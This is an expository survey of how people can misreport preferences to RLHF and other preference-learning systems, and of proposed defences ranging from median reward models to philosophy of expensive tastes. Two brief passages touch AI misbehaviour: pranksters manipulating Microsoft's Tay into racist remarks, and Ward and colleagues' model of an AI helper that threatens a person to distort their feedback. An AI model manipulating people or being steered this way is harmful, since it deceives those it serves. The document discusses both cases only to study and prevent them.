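RLHF can be made fully strategyproof, but this can greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues score a labeler's best output as 1 and prove that, with $k$ labelers, any strategyproof method must in its worst case fall short of the best average by at least $(k-1)/k$. With ten labelers, that worst case leaves at most a tenth of the available welfare.

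The proof turns elections into training problems, with candidates as outputs and voters as labelers. Each labeler gets a utility of 1 from their first choice, just under 1 from their second and almost 0 from the rest. A strategyproof training method would therefore be a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, it must either always follow the same labeler's preferences or choose from at most two outputs.

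Suppose the method picks whichever output the first of ten labelers likes best, and that labeler likes A best and B almost as much. If the other nine like B best and A least, the method produces A, which has an average rating of about 0.1, when B would have averaged almost 1. A method that always chooses between the same two outputs can do even worse, because all ten labelers may consider both nearly worthless.

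Adding chance to the rule doesn't remove the problem. Imagine ten friends who each have a different favourite trip and who all like Madeira almost as much. If they use a random dictatorship, they draw one person by lot and book that person's favourite, so they never go to Madeira. Each friend has a one in ten chance of a trip they like, even though booking Madeira would have guaranteed one for all ten.

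The paper's proof for lotteries assumes that every strategyproof lottery is a mixture of dictatorships and choices between fixed pairs, which is slightly too narrow. A rule that picks a person at random and then tosses a coin between that person's two favourite options is also strategyproof. It would send the ten friends to Madeira half the time, and it would give Ann 0.725 and Bob 0.75, more than either gets from the ordinary coin toss. But it sometimes picks a second choice when everyone agrees on the first, and its welfare falls back to a tenth of what is available if the ten friends' shared compromise is everybody's third choice.

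All of this concerns the worst case. As the thermostat shows, a rule can do much better when preferences have some structure.

### A median for reward models

Kleine Buening and colleagues carry the idea of the median over to RLHF. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps ("MLE" stands for maximum likelihood estimate):

1. Take each labeler's comparisons separately and find the weights that make those answers most likely.
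2. Around each estimate, mark out the range of weights that the data cannot rule out.
3. For each feature, take the median of the labelers' weights. Do this for every combination of weights within the ranges, which gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score each candidate model by the reward it would earn under the least favourable of those medians, and choose the model with the highest score.

The semicolon attack fails here, because nine of the ten labelers give semicolons a weight of zero and so the median is zero too.

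More generally, a labeler who wants longer answers has nothing to gain by lying. If the median weight on length is already positive, the model will make its answers as long as it can. If the median is negative, this labeler's weight is already above it, so exaggerating the weight doesn't move the median, and the labeler could move it only by claiming to want shorter answers.

That reasoning treats each feature as a separate decision, so it has to assume that the model can combine any level of one feature with any level of another. In practice, features often conflict. For example, a chatbot can't make an answer both very short and very thorough. When features conflict, a labeler might gain by misreporting their preference about one to get more of another.

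If the developers knew the labelers' weights exactly, the method would be fully strategyproof under this assumption. With finite data, an error in one estimate can shift the median and leave a small reward for lying. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the gain is at most about

$$\kappa_i \sqrt{d/n}$$

where $d$ is the number of features. Getting four times as many comparisons from each labeler therefore halves the limit. The factor $\kappa_i$ is small when labeler $i$'s comparisons give good information about every model that the developers might end up with. Good information about the best model is not enough, since a liar may be steering towards a different one.

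If everyone is honest, the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most about

$$\sqrt{d/k} + \kappa^{*} k \sqrt{d/n}$$

where $\kappa^{*}$ depends only on how well the data cover the best model. The first term shrinks as labelers join, but the second grows. To stop it growing, developers who double the number of labelers need four times as many comparisons from each.

The first term also depends on the proof's assumption that the median weight approaches the average weight as the number of labelers grows. This is true when opinions are spread evenly around the average, but it can fail when they are lopsided. Suppose 60 labelers mildly want more flattery, with a weight of 1, and 40 strongly object to it, with a weight of −5. The median is 1, so the model flatters. The average is −1.4, so the labelers as a whole would be better off if it didn't. Recruiting thousands more in the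 same proportions wouldn't change this. Using the median stops people from gaining by exaggerating how much they care, but it does so by ignoring most of the information about how much they actually care.

### Menus, votes and lots

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, set aside the problem of estimating preferences and ask which ways of combining them are strategyproof. They consider a model that faces questions with two possible answers. For question $z$, let $\alpha_z$ be the difference between the two answers' features and $p_z$ the probability that the model gives the first answer. The model's impact is the average over all the questions it will meet in use:

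$$\psi = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\alpha_z \left(p_z - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right]$$

A person with weights $\theta_n$ then gets welfare $\theta_n \cdot \psi$, measured relative to a model that answers every question by tossing a coin. A model affects people's welfare only through its impact $\psi$, so choosing a model amounts to choosing $\psi$ from the set of possible impacts.

A strategyproof rule gives each person their favourite item from a menu of possible outcomes that depends only on what the others report. In the thermostat example, with Ben at 25 and Chloe at 26, Ana's menu under the median is every temperature from 25 to 26, and an honest report gets her 25, the closest to her ideal of 23. If the rule instead averages the reports, which must be between 18 and 30, her menu runs from 23 to 27. That menu includes her ideal, but an honest report gets her 24.7, so she has to lie to get 23.

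Developers can build such a rule by holding a separate vote on every question. Each person's vote shows which answer they prefer but not how strongly, so no one can exaggerate. The developers may settle each question by majority, require a larger majority, or have the model give each answer in proportion to its votes. People have no reason to vote dishonestly as long as voting for an answer never makes it less likely.

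Giving each answer in proportion to its votes is a form of random dictatorship, because it is equivalent to picking a person at random for each question and answering as that person would. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that developers can train a single model whose own randomness gives everybody the same expected welfare as the lottery would, or as close to it as they like, so they don't have to run the lottery or keep a separate model for each person.

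Ordinary RLHF comes close to this rule under some conditions. If labelers always choose the answer they prefer, and the questions in training match those in use, RLHF has the same effect as letting the model answer in proportion to the votes, and is therefore strategyproof. This is consistent with the example with answers A to D, where a labeler gained by lying, because the developers use the model differently in the two cases. In the strategyproof case, the model keeps answering two-way questions, so a labeler who marks A below C will sometimes get C when A was available. If the developers instead train a chatbot to produce the highest-scoring answer, C never wins and the labeler loses nothing by lying.

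When labelers are noisy, RLHF rewards exaggeration even if they only choose between two answers. The standard formula assumes that someone with a mild preference picks the answer they prefer perhaps 60% of the time. If they pick it every time, they move the model further toward their preference, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that more exaggeration is always better for the labeler. This is an odd kind of lie, because the labeler never picks the answer they like less, and many labelers would think they were just being careful.

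In theory, there is no limit to how much welfare random dictatorship can lose. The worst cases arise when a small group feels strongly about something and almost everyone else leans slightly the other way. To estimate the loss in practice, Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted weights to people's choices in four existing datasets, including one with 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. They then gave everyone an equal chance of being the dictator and compared the total welfare with the highest total possible.

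| Decision | Welfare lost | Average lead of majority over minority |
|---|---|---|
| Who should receive a kidney | 15.7% | 66 points |
| Which chatbot answer is better | 26.0% | 60 points |
| Where to send surplus food | 31.0% | 52 points |
| Whom to save in a trolley problem | 41.8% | 41 points |

The rule loses less welfare when people agree more. These losses are far below the worst case, but a quarter of the available welfare is a lot to give up on chatbot answers. The problem of units also affects these figures, because the totals count people who answer consistently as having more at stake.

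The benchmark may also be too high. The highest possible total is what an ideal rule would achieve if everyone were honest, but such a rule would give people reasons to lie. Random dictatorship gives Ann and Bob 0.65 and 0.7, the same as they get when both exaggerate under the rule that adds up their scores. If both would lie under that rule, they lose nothing by using the lottery instead, and it protects a friend who stays honest.

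On the chatbot data, random dictatorship, RLHF and the model with the highest total each left some people worse off than random answers would have. Wojtowicz and colleagues also design models that guarantee everyone a minimum level of welfare by giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. As in the MaxMin example, this gives people a reason to look worse off than they are.

### Charging for influence

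The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply when the designer can use money, because everyone prefers paying less to paying more. The classic scheme, named after the economists Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, charges each person for the loss their report causes everybody else.

Suppose a full point on the holiday scale is worth £100 to both Ann and Bob. Without Ann, the assistant would book the beach, worth £100 to Bob. With her, it books Madeira, worth £80 to him, so Ann pays the £20 difference. By the same reasoning, Bob pays £20 too. If Ann lies to get the Alps, the trip is worth £20 more to her, but Bob's loss rises to £60 and her payment rises by £40, so the lie leaves her £20 worse off.

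The payments can't simply go to the other friend. If Bob received Ann's £20 as compensation, he would have a reason to overstate his loss. If the money goes to a third party, each friend gets a trip worth £80 and pays £20, which leaves them with £60 each. The free coin toss was worth £65 to Ann and £70 to Bob. Charging for influence gets the friends to Madeira, but in this example each pays more than they gain from the better trip. The scheme also gives more influence to people who can afford to pay more.

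A 2024 scheme by Sun and colleagues uses payments to make honesty worthwhile when developers fine-tune a language model on several parties' reward models. Hao and Duan (2026), who cite the scheme in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, object that settling a payment for every question is costly when the workers are people on their phones. Kleine Buening and colleagues also consider payments impractical for many real uses. Payments put a price on influence itself, unlike mechanisms that rely on the burden misleading behaviour places on the person who engages in it.

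### Earning influence through accuracy

Hao and Duan use influence as the reward instead of money. In their model, a navigation service asks drivers how likely it is that a road is congested, and averages the answers, giving some drivers more weight than others. Later it learns the truth from sensors in the road and updates each driver's weight:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t\,(1 - \alpha e_t)$$

Here $e_t$ is the average squared difference between the driver's answers and the truth, and $\alpha$ sets how harshly the service punishes errors. Every driver's weight falls over time, but it falls more slowly for accurate drivers.

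The choice of squared error matters because some other scoring rules reward exaggeration. If a driver thinks there is a 60% chance of congestion, an honest answer has the lowest expected squared error, at 0.24, compared with 0.28 for an answer of 80% and 0.4 for an answer of 100%. Hao and Duan contrast this with a service that gives a weight of 1 for answers within 0.2 of the truth, 0.5 for answers within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The same driver can then expect a weight of 0.3 from honesty and 0.6 from claiming to be at least 80% sure. They prove that under the squared-error rule, drivers do best by being honest, and the service's average error falls over time to at most that of the single best driver.

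The scheme solves a different problem from Ann and Bob's. It assumes that drivers want a larger weight and don't care what the service concludes, and it requires a fact to check their answers against. No measurement can show whether Madeira is better than the beach. People's answers could be checked against the majority's instead, but Hao and Duan prove that a common scheme of this kind is not truthful, because workers can seem more reliable by agreeing with everyone else, so it would reward conformity on questions of taste.

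### Giving everyone an AI lawyer

Another proposal is to let people game the rule on equal terms by giving each person an "AI lawyer", an agent that learns what its client wants and then makes whatever claims will serve the client best. People would have no reason to lie to their own lawyers, and skilled liars would lose their advantage.

But the lawyers would still have a strong incentive to mislead the system. Suppose it considers only trips that both friends prefer to staying at home. Ann's lawyer can then claim that she would rather stay at home than go to Madeira or the beach, which leaves only the Alps. If Bob's lawyer claims that he would rather stay at home than go anywhere but the beach, no trip is left and the friends stay at home. The payoffs are the same as when Ann and Bob bound themselves with promises, so the friends again risk missing their holiday.

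Each lawyer balances the chance of a better deal against the risk of no deal, and as long as lying is worth some risk, there is still a chance that the talks fail. The proposal arose in a discussion of how a very powerful AI should combine everyone's values, where failing to agree might kill everyone. A milder fallback would do less harm each time the talks failed, so the lawyers would be willing to risk it more often.

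### Groups, and people who misunderstand the rule

Strategyproofness protects a rule only against people who lie alone. For a chatbot with thousands of labelers, an organised group is a more serious threat than any individual, and some rules resist groups better than others. Hao and Duan note that the median on a single line resists manipulation even by groups. Ana and Chloe, for example, can't both gain by conspiring, because any move away from 25 takes the house further from what one of them wants.

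Voting on each question separately is more vulnerable to manipulation. Suppose Dev badly wants a chatbot to swear and would slightly prefer it not to use emojis. Eve badly wants emojis and would slightly prefer no swearing. Fay wants neither. If everyone votes honestly, a majority rejects each proposal. If Dev and Eve agree to vote for each other's proposal, both pass. Dev and Eve are happier, but Fay gets a chatbot that swears and uses emojis. Rules that charge people whose claims change the result can fail too. If two friends with the same tastes both claim that the Alps are worth £500 to them, neither claim changes the result by itself, so neither friend pays anything.

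A conspiracy can also be harmless. Under random dictatorship, Ann and Bob could agree to both name Madeira, which would get them 0.8 each instead of 0.65 and 0.7. But the agreement is hard to keep, because if Bob sticks to it, Ann can expect 0.9 by naming the Alps, and Bob has the same incentive to break it.

One person can pose as a group by opening several accounts. Ten accounts give that person ten chances of being drawn in a lottery, and with enough accounts they can move a median. The designer therefore has to control who takes part and how much each participant counts. As Wojtowicz and colleagues point out, this concentrates power in whoever sets the weights, but RLHF developers already have that power when they choose which labelers to hire.

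A strategyproof rule makes honesty each person's best strategy, but people still have to believe that it does. Suppose the three housemates have spent years exaggerating their preferences to a thermostat that averages their answers. Ana says 18, Ben 27 and Chloe 30, which keeps the house at 25. The landlord switches the thermostat to the median, but nobody reads the notice, so they all give the same answers as before. The house goes to 27, which is too warm for all three. Ben's answer is now the median, so he could fix this by reporting the temperature he actually wants.

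Some strategyproof rules are much easier to explain than others. A random dictatorship can be explained in one sentence: "If we draw your name, we book the trip you named." Wojtowicz and colleagues add that people who don't know their chances of being drawn still do best by reporting honestly, as long as those chances don't depend on what they report. But few labelers could check that a pessimistic median of maximum likelihood estimates makes lying pointless. Most would have to trust the developers, and a labeler who suspects that the developers are really taking an average still has the same reason to exaggerate.

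## The view that systems should learn from costly behaviour

Ana loses nothing by saying she prefers 21 degrees when she likes 23, but she would be cold if she slept at 21. People who favour learning from costly behaviour would keep the aggregation rule and change what the assistant learns from. They would have it learn from what people do when faking would hurt them, or from records made when nobody had a reason to fake.

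Statements that users give up nothing to make carry little information when the user and the learner want different things. *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues, 2026) analyses a learner that tries to match a number only the user knows, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The user wants the learner's answer to be too high by an amount $b$, and the learner knows this. If $b$ is 0.1, the user can credibly convey only whether the number is above or below 0.3. Once $b$ reaches 0.25, the learner does best to ignore the user.

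### Acting first, sharing later

Fickinger and colleagues propose a two-stage game. People first work for themselves, which earns them a reward and shows the system what they like. The system then acts to maximise the sum of everyone's rewards, as far as it can infer them. Anyone who wants to mislead it has to give up some of their first-stage reward. Fickinger and colleagues call the game collegial if people obtain a large enough share of their rewards through their own actions.

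Person $i$ chooses the behaviour $\tau_i$ that maximises

$$\beta R_i(\tau_i) + \mathbb{E}\,R_i(g(\tau_i, \tau_{-i}))$$

where $R_i$ is the person's reward, $\tau_{-i}$ is everyone else's behaviour and $g$ turns all the behaviour into the system's action. Here $\beta$ measures how much the first stage matters to the person compared with the second. (It is not the $\beta$ in the formula for noisy choice.)

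Suppose each of three housemates controls the heater in their own bedroom for a while, and the assistant then sets one temperature for the whole house. A person's discomfort each night is the square of the difference between the temperature and their ideal. The assistant chooses the average of the three ideals because this minimises total discomfort. Ben and Chloe honestly set their bedrooms to 25 and 26, and Ana can choose how to set hers.

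| Ana's bedroom | House | Her discomfort per bedroom night | Her discomfort per house night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 24.7 | 0 | 2.8 |
| 22 | 24.3 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 21 | 24 | 4 | 1 |
| 18 | 23 | 25 | 0 |

If the bedroom nights didn't matter to her, Ana would choose 18, which brings the house to exactly 23. This is easy to work out, and Fickinger and colleagues prove that a computer can quickly do the same against a widely used family of learning algorithms, so designers can't count on manipulation being too difficult. But if there is one bedroom night for every house night, Ana loses as much as she gains by moving from 23 to 22, and larger lies leave her worse off. With more bedroom nights than that, honesty is strictly better.

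This assumes that Ben and Chloe are honest. If they might choose anything from 18 to 30, Ana needs three bedroom nights for every house night for honesty to be her best choice whatever they do.

For a single decision, the general condition is

$$\beta > \frac{M}{\gamma}$$

where $M$ is the most that the system's action can be worth to anyone, and $\gamma$ is the least that anyone loses by choosing something other than a favourite. A lie costs at least $\beta\gamma$ and gains at most $M$, so under this condition it never pays. The result holds for any aggregation rule, which is how the proposal gets round the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

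The guarantee no longer holds when people can tell very small lies. Ana's dial moves in whole degrees, but if it moved smoothly, and there were as many bedroom nights as house nights, she would set her bedroom to 22.5, because the first half-degree would hardly bother her. No value of $\beta$ would make her perfectly honest, since $\gamma$ would shrink to zero. Still, her lie would be half a degree instead of five, and the house would end up at 24.5 instead of 24.7.

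Fickinger and colleagues find a similar partial benefit in voting. Three people vote on three options, with ties broken at random, and each person's utilities add up to 1. An honest vote can backfire only if the other two people split between your second and third choices. It then produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 to you on average, so you do better by switching to your second choice if that is worth more than 1/3, which is true for a third of all possible utilities. If you also receive whatever you vote for, and it matters to you as much as the result, switching is better for only a ninth of them.

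Fickinger and colleagues give the real-world example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Pranksters got it to make racist remarks in less than a day. The researchers argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where sending an offensive message has consequences for the sender.

### What favourites leave out

Now suppose Ann and Bob take solo holidays before the assistant books their joint trip. Ann loses at least 0.2 each time she goes somewhere other than the Alps, and the joint trip is worth at most 1 to her, so she would never gain by faking more than five solo trips. In an early version of the proposal by Fickinger and colleagues, each person's most frequent choice counts as their vote. Ann would have to fake at least half of her trips to change her vote, so she would not gain by doing so if she took more than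 ten.

The assistant learns only that Ann likes the Alps and Bob likes the beach. Neither ever goes to Madeira, which has the highest total, so watching them for longer won't show how much they like it. If Ann's choices were noisy, occasional trips to Madeira would show that she likes it too. But like a noisy labeler, she could exaggerate her preference without losing anything by always choosing the Alps. Costly behaviour stops people from pretending to have a different favourite, but it doesn't stop them from overstating how much they prefer the favourite they have.

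The proposed remedy is to grant each choice only once. Ann gets the Alps, then Madeira, then the beach, and people who want good things sooner have a reason to choose in their true order. An option earns 1 point when someone picks it first, 1/2 when second and 1/3 when third. Half the time, the system then chooses an option with probability proportional to its points, and otherwise it gives every option an equal chance. Ann and Bob would go to Madeira about 30% of the time and could expect 0.70 and 0.73, slightly more than the 0.65 and 0.70 they get from a coin toss, but the system must first give each of them three holidays.

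### Patient people can afford to pretend

Immediate costs may not deter someone who expects the system to be around for years. Economists study this problem in Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds. A leader who doesn't know what the follower wants can try to learn it from those responses.

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a ranger who can guard only one of two conservation areas at a time. A poacher loses 1 if caught. One type of poacher gains 1 from raiding either area unguarded, while the other gains 3 from the first area and 1/3 from the second. The ranger should guard the first area three-quarters of the time against a poacher who prefers it, which leaves that poacher with an average of 0, and should split the time evenly against a poacher who values the areas equally. A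 poacher who prefers the first area therefore does better by acting as if the areas were equally valuable while the ranger is learning. The ranger then guards each area half the time, and raiding the first is worth 1 on average to that poacher.

The ranger can prevent this with almost no loss by guarding the first area very slightly more than the second. A poacher who values both equally will then raid the second. An impostor must do the same to keep up the pretence, and loses out. The same principle applies in Fickinger and colleagues' game, where the pretence fails once it requires behaviour that the pretender dislikes. But Gan and colleagues prove that finding the leader's best policy is computationally hard in general. They also show that deception can help both sides. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a follower who pretends to enjoy cooperating persuades the leader to cooperate,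 and both do better as a result.

Gan and colleagues' poacher can imitate only a type on the ranger's list. In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) let the follower imitate any type, and prove that a computer can always find the best false preferences efficiently. One of their examples amounts to an offer to split a prize worth 1. The leader proposes a division, and the follower either accepts or takes a fallback, which leaves the leader with nothing. The leader offers 0.1 to a follower whose fallback is worth 0.1, but that follower can get 0.9 by behaving as if the fallback were worth 0.9.

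To keep this up, the follower has to turn down every offer between 0.1 and 0.9 while the leader is learning. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the follower cares about the future. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2013) proves that if a buyer values future purchases as much as present ones, a seller can't profit from anything it learns from the buyer's past behaviour. The same trade-off applies to Ana. If the assistant watches her bedroom for ten nights and then controls the house for ten years, setting the bedroom to 18 causes her 250 points of discomfort and spares her about 10,000.

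A learner can make pretending less attractive by reacting slowly. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, consider people who value each round at a fraction $\delta$ of the one before, with payoffs between 0 and 1. If the learner waits $D$ rounds before using what it sees, nobody will sacrifice more than

$$\frac{\delta^D}{1-\delta}$$

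in any round to mislead it. With $\delta = 0.9$, a delay of about 50 rounds brings this down to 0.05. With $\delta = 0.99$, it takes about 760 rounds, by which time the learner's information about what people want may be badly out of date.

### Records from before the system

Another way to avoid strategic behaviour is to learn from what people did before they knew a system would be watching. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. Jeon and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is pristine, people must have been walking round it, so the robot should too. Shah and colleagues' algorithm works backwards from the state of a room to the preferences that would have produced it.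 In simple simulated environments, it inferred which side effects to avoid and how people wanted things organised.

The carpet is good evidence because nobody kept it clean to influence a robot. But people also behave strategically towards one another. If the housemates have fought over the thermostat for years, its records will be full of exaggerated settings, even though none were meant for an AI. The carpet also shows only what the household did as a whole, not how much each person cared. And the supply of records made without an AI in mind is limited, because people who expect future systems to read today's data already have a reason to shape it.

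Old records may also describe preferences that people no longer have. *PRISM-X* (2026) recontacted 530 people who had described in 2023 how they wanted an AI to behave, and let them revise their descriptions. The average edit was 57 characters, but the standard deviation was 105, so some people rewrote far more than others. Edit length is only a rough guide to how much a preference has changed, since adding "not" can reverse a preference.

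Even a recorded change can be hard to interpret. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) finds that some people's moral choices shifted because they had started to consider fewer factors, which might be a deliberate change of mind or just fatigue. Early behaviour can also mislead, because people may still be working out what suits them. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) note that the usual methods assume people already act almost optimally. They prove that some methods can still recover the preferences of a person who is learning, while in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

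### Detecting lies and ruling them out

With a perfect lie detector, the assistant could go back to asking questions, but people could still change what they want, as Ann did, or deceive themselves. If Ana had complained about stuffy rooms for so long that she believed she liked 21 degrees, she would pass any test of sincerity even though she still sleeps best at 23.

Costly behaviour is somewhat better evidence here, because Ana has to sleep at 21 and the bad nights may change her mind. But a drawback deters only people who notice it. If she blames the mattress for the bad nights, her bedroom records will still match what she says. And if she really has come to prefer 21, the cold bedroom doesn't bother her, so this kind of evidence can't distinguish a cultivated preference from any other.

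Designers could instead build in a prior, a set of assumptions about what people are likely to want before the system sees any evidence. A sensible prior would discount the labeler who claimed to care passionately about semicolons, but it is less effective against believable lies. Suppose the assistant assumes that most people like about 24 degrees, so it moves its estimate only halfway from 24 to whatever a person reports. Ana can undo this by exaggerating twice as much. To pass for someone who likes 21, she says 18. A hard limit works better. If the assistant rules out any preference below 20, Ana can't get the house below 23.7. But the assistant will also misjudge any housemate who really does sleep best at 17.

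Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) develop one such assumption in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, though they designed it to stop AI agents from manipulating humans, not to stop humans from misreporting. Their "shared value prior" assumes that everyone wants similar things. In their example, two people each have an AI helper that must learn its own user's wishes, and one helper can use threats to keep the other person from answering honestly. If that helper assumes that the two people are alike, it can learn about its own user from the other person's honest answer, so it has a reason to listen instead of making threats.

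The helpers can make either 90 vaccines of one type or 50 of each of two types. A person values each vaccine of the first type at $\theta$ and each of the second at $1-\theta$, so 50 of each are always worth 50, and 90 of the first type are worth more only if $\theta$ is above 5/9. If the two people name different favourites, their values of $\theta$ are on opposite sides of 1/2. A helper that knows these values differ by less than 1/18 can then work out that both people would prefer 50 of each to 90 of their favourite.

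A similar assumption about people would limit how unusual a liar could claim to be, but it has to be true. An assistant that assumed housemates' ideal temperatures were always within two degrees of each other could not accept honest reports of 23 from Ana and 26 from Chloe. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their own assumption may be false. They add that it helps less as the helper becomes sure of its own user's wishes, because the helper then has less to learn from anyone else.

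### Stating, showing and having no preference

Choices can be better evidence than words even when nobody has a reason to lie. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions telling an AI agent how to choose for them. The researchers gave one copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a person's choices and another copy the person's instructions, and had each predict what that person would choose in 13 new pairs. The copy with the choices was right 74% of the time, the copy with the instructions 71%, and a copy with neither 65%. Two well-chosen lottery decisions were as informative as the written instructions.

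Participants could earn more if the agents understood them, so the gap reflects how hard it is to describe one's own preferences, not dishonesty. Accuracy rose to 73% when Claude wrote the instructions from a person's choices. However, the written instructions worked better than choices for 28% of people. The experiment supports learning from choices, but it doesn't test whether costs keep people honest.

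Rating a chatbot's answers is behaviour too, but it requires no sacrifice from the labeler and can reward things they never meant to endorse. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,396 people who said how much they valued seven qualities, such as factual accuracy and creativity, and then rated answers from 21 models. Length, formatting and other features the survey hadn't asked about were linked to the ratings at least as strongly as the text features the researchers had chosen to represent those qualities. The survey answers were still informative, since people who said they valued a quality tended to favour models that other participants considered strong on it. A system trained only on the ratings might learn to write longer answers for someone who wanted more accurate ones.

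Some ratings may reflect no real preference, so Ghafouri and colleagues checked whether people rate consistently. In one dataset, when the same person rated two nearly identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 about a fifth of the time. One labeler rated the same exchange of greetings three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. Of 44 cases in which someone gave clearly different scores to exactly the same exchange, Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 to having no opinion and 14 to opinions formed on the spot. They accept that labelers often have stable preferences when one answer is plainly better, and that nobody yet knows whether filtering out inconsistent labelers produces better models.

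One recommendation is to repeat and reword questions to find out which answers are stable. This would help with careless labelers but could give strategic ones more influence. Someone who always marks down answers with emojis, to push the model as far as possible, will look consistent. If developers give less weight to labelers whose answers vary, that person's share of the influence grows.

### Who can afford to fake

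Costly behaviour also deters lying only if the person minds the cost. If Ana buys a heated blanket, she can set her bedroom to 18 and stay warm, so her discomfort on bedroom nights is zero in every row of the table. She can then mislead the assistant as easily as if it had simply asked what she prefers. Costs in money have the same weakness, because a £50 heating bill is trivial for one housemate and a week's food for another. Fickinger and colleagues make this objection to voting schemes that let people pay to express stronger preferences, but it also applies to their own proposal. Their guarantee requires $\beta$ to be high enough for every person in the group, including the one who minds faking the least.

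A system that learns from costly behaviour can also misread people with little money, even when they aren't trying to mislead it. Suppose Ben keeps his bedroom at 17°C because he can't afford to heat it to 25°C. His assistant concludes that he likes the cold and lowers the temperature of the whole house, even if the landlord pays for the shared heating. Ben could tell the assistant that it has made a mistake, but an assistant that trusts only costly behaviour would have no reason to believe him.

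## The view that preferences acquired for advantage should be discounted

Ana's bedroom records can show that she now sleeps well at 21 degrees, but not how she came to like the cold. People who take the third view think this history matters and would have the assistant give her new preference less weight, or none. Political philosophers have argued since the early 1980s over the closely related question of what a society owes people who have given themselves expensive tastes.

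### Louis asks for more

The argument began with equality of welfare. Supporters of this theory would move resources between people until no further transfer could make them more equal in welfare, meaning roughly how satisfied they are. Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, grants that the theory has immediate appeal, since it seems to explain why a rich man writing a will should leave more to a child who is blind. But by the same reasoning, someone who needs champagne to be happy should get more than someone content with beer, and Dworkin thinks most people would reject that.

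Dworkin's main example is Louis, who deliberately trains himself to need ancient claret and plovers' eggs to be as satisfied as everyone else, and then asks for a bigger allowance. Suppose 1,000 people, including Louis, have £100 each and get one unit of welfare from every pound. After Louis changes his tastes, a pound gives him only half a unit, so his £100 gives him 50 units. To make everyone's welfare equal again, the other 999 must each give him about 10p. Louis then has nearly £200 to spend and 99.9 units of welfare, the same as everyone else.

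Louis's own welfare has gone down slightly, so he can't have chosen his taste to be more satisfied. Perhaps he thinks a refined life is a better one. Ana, by contrast, changed her taste only because of what the assistant would do in response. Louis may not have chosen his to gain an advantage over anyone.

Dworkin argues that we can refuse Louis only if we think he is asking for more than his fair share, and that this requires an idea of fair shares that doesn't depend on welfare. Dworkin therefore proposes that people have equal resources and pay for their own tastes out of them. How Louis acquired his taste hardly matters on this view, because a man who had always loved claret would get the same share, unless he regarded his taste as a craving he wished he didn't have.

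### Tastes people choose and tastes they are stuck with

In 1989, Richard Arneson and G. A. Cohen gave a simpler reason for refusing to compensate Louis, which is that he chose to develop his expensive tastes. Arneson proposed equality of opportunity for welfare. People should have equal chances of a satisfying life, but those who end up less satisfied because of their own choices have no claim to compensation from others. Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, agrees about Louis but would equalise access to "advantage", which includes resources as well as welfare, because a disabled man with a sunny temperament might not qualify for a wheelchair if only welfare counted.

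Cohen and Dworkin would both turn Louis down, but they disagree about Paul. Paul loves photography, which he can't afford, and Fred loves fishing, which is cheap. Paul has always hated fishing and can't help it. Cohen would subsidise Paul's photography, while Dworkin would not, since Paul can afford to go fishing as easily as Fred can. Cohen also mentions people who feel the cold more than others and need heavy sweaters and a lot of fuel to be comfortable. If Chloe wants the house at 26 degrees because she is one of them, her preference should count in full.

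Under Cohen's test, people are responsible for a taste if they could have avoided acquiring it or could now unlearn it. By this test Ana is responsible for hers, because she could have avoided acquiring it and could probably unlearn it by sleeping with the window shut. Cohen adds that someone who cultivates an expensive taste does nothing wrong, but that it is "nobody else's business to pick up the tab".

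Even Cohen thinks people can sometimes choose a taste and still have a claim to have it satisfied. Jude, another of Dworkin's characters, had such modest desires that he needed far less money than other people to be equally satisfied. Then he read Hemingway and acquired a taste for bullfights, so he now needs more than before, but still less than everybody else. Under Arneson's principle, Jude would get no extra money, because he could have kept his modest desires. Cohen sees no injustice in paying for his trip to Spain, because Jude would still have fewer resources than others and only the same welfare. A designer who followed Cohen would therefore have to consider how well a person was doing overall before discounting a preference they had chosen.

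In the 2004 essay "Expensive Taste Rides Again", Cohen still defended equal access to advantage, according to Metapsychology's review of *Dworkin and His Critics*, the book containing the essay. But Knight (2009), in *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment*, notes that Cohen had given up the view that people can never claim compensation for disadvantages they chose. The exception is for tastes that rest on a judgment of value, such as those of someone who learns to love a difficult kind of music because they are convinced it is great. Cohen had already pointed out in 1989 that such a person would regret the price of the concerts, not the love of the music.

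This exception might cover Louis, if he really thinks a life with claret is better. It doesn't cover Ana, who never thought cold rooms were better than warm ones and only wanted to move an average. Since Cohen exempts tastes that people acquire because they see value in them, preferences acquired purely for advantage are among the clearest cases left to discount.

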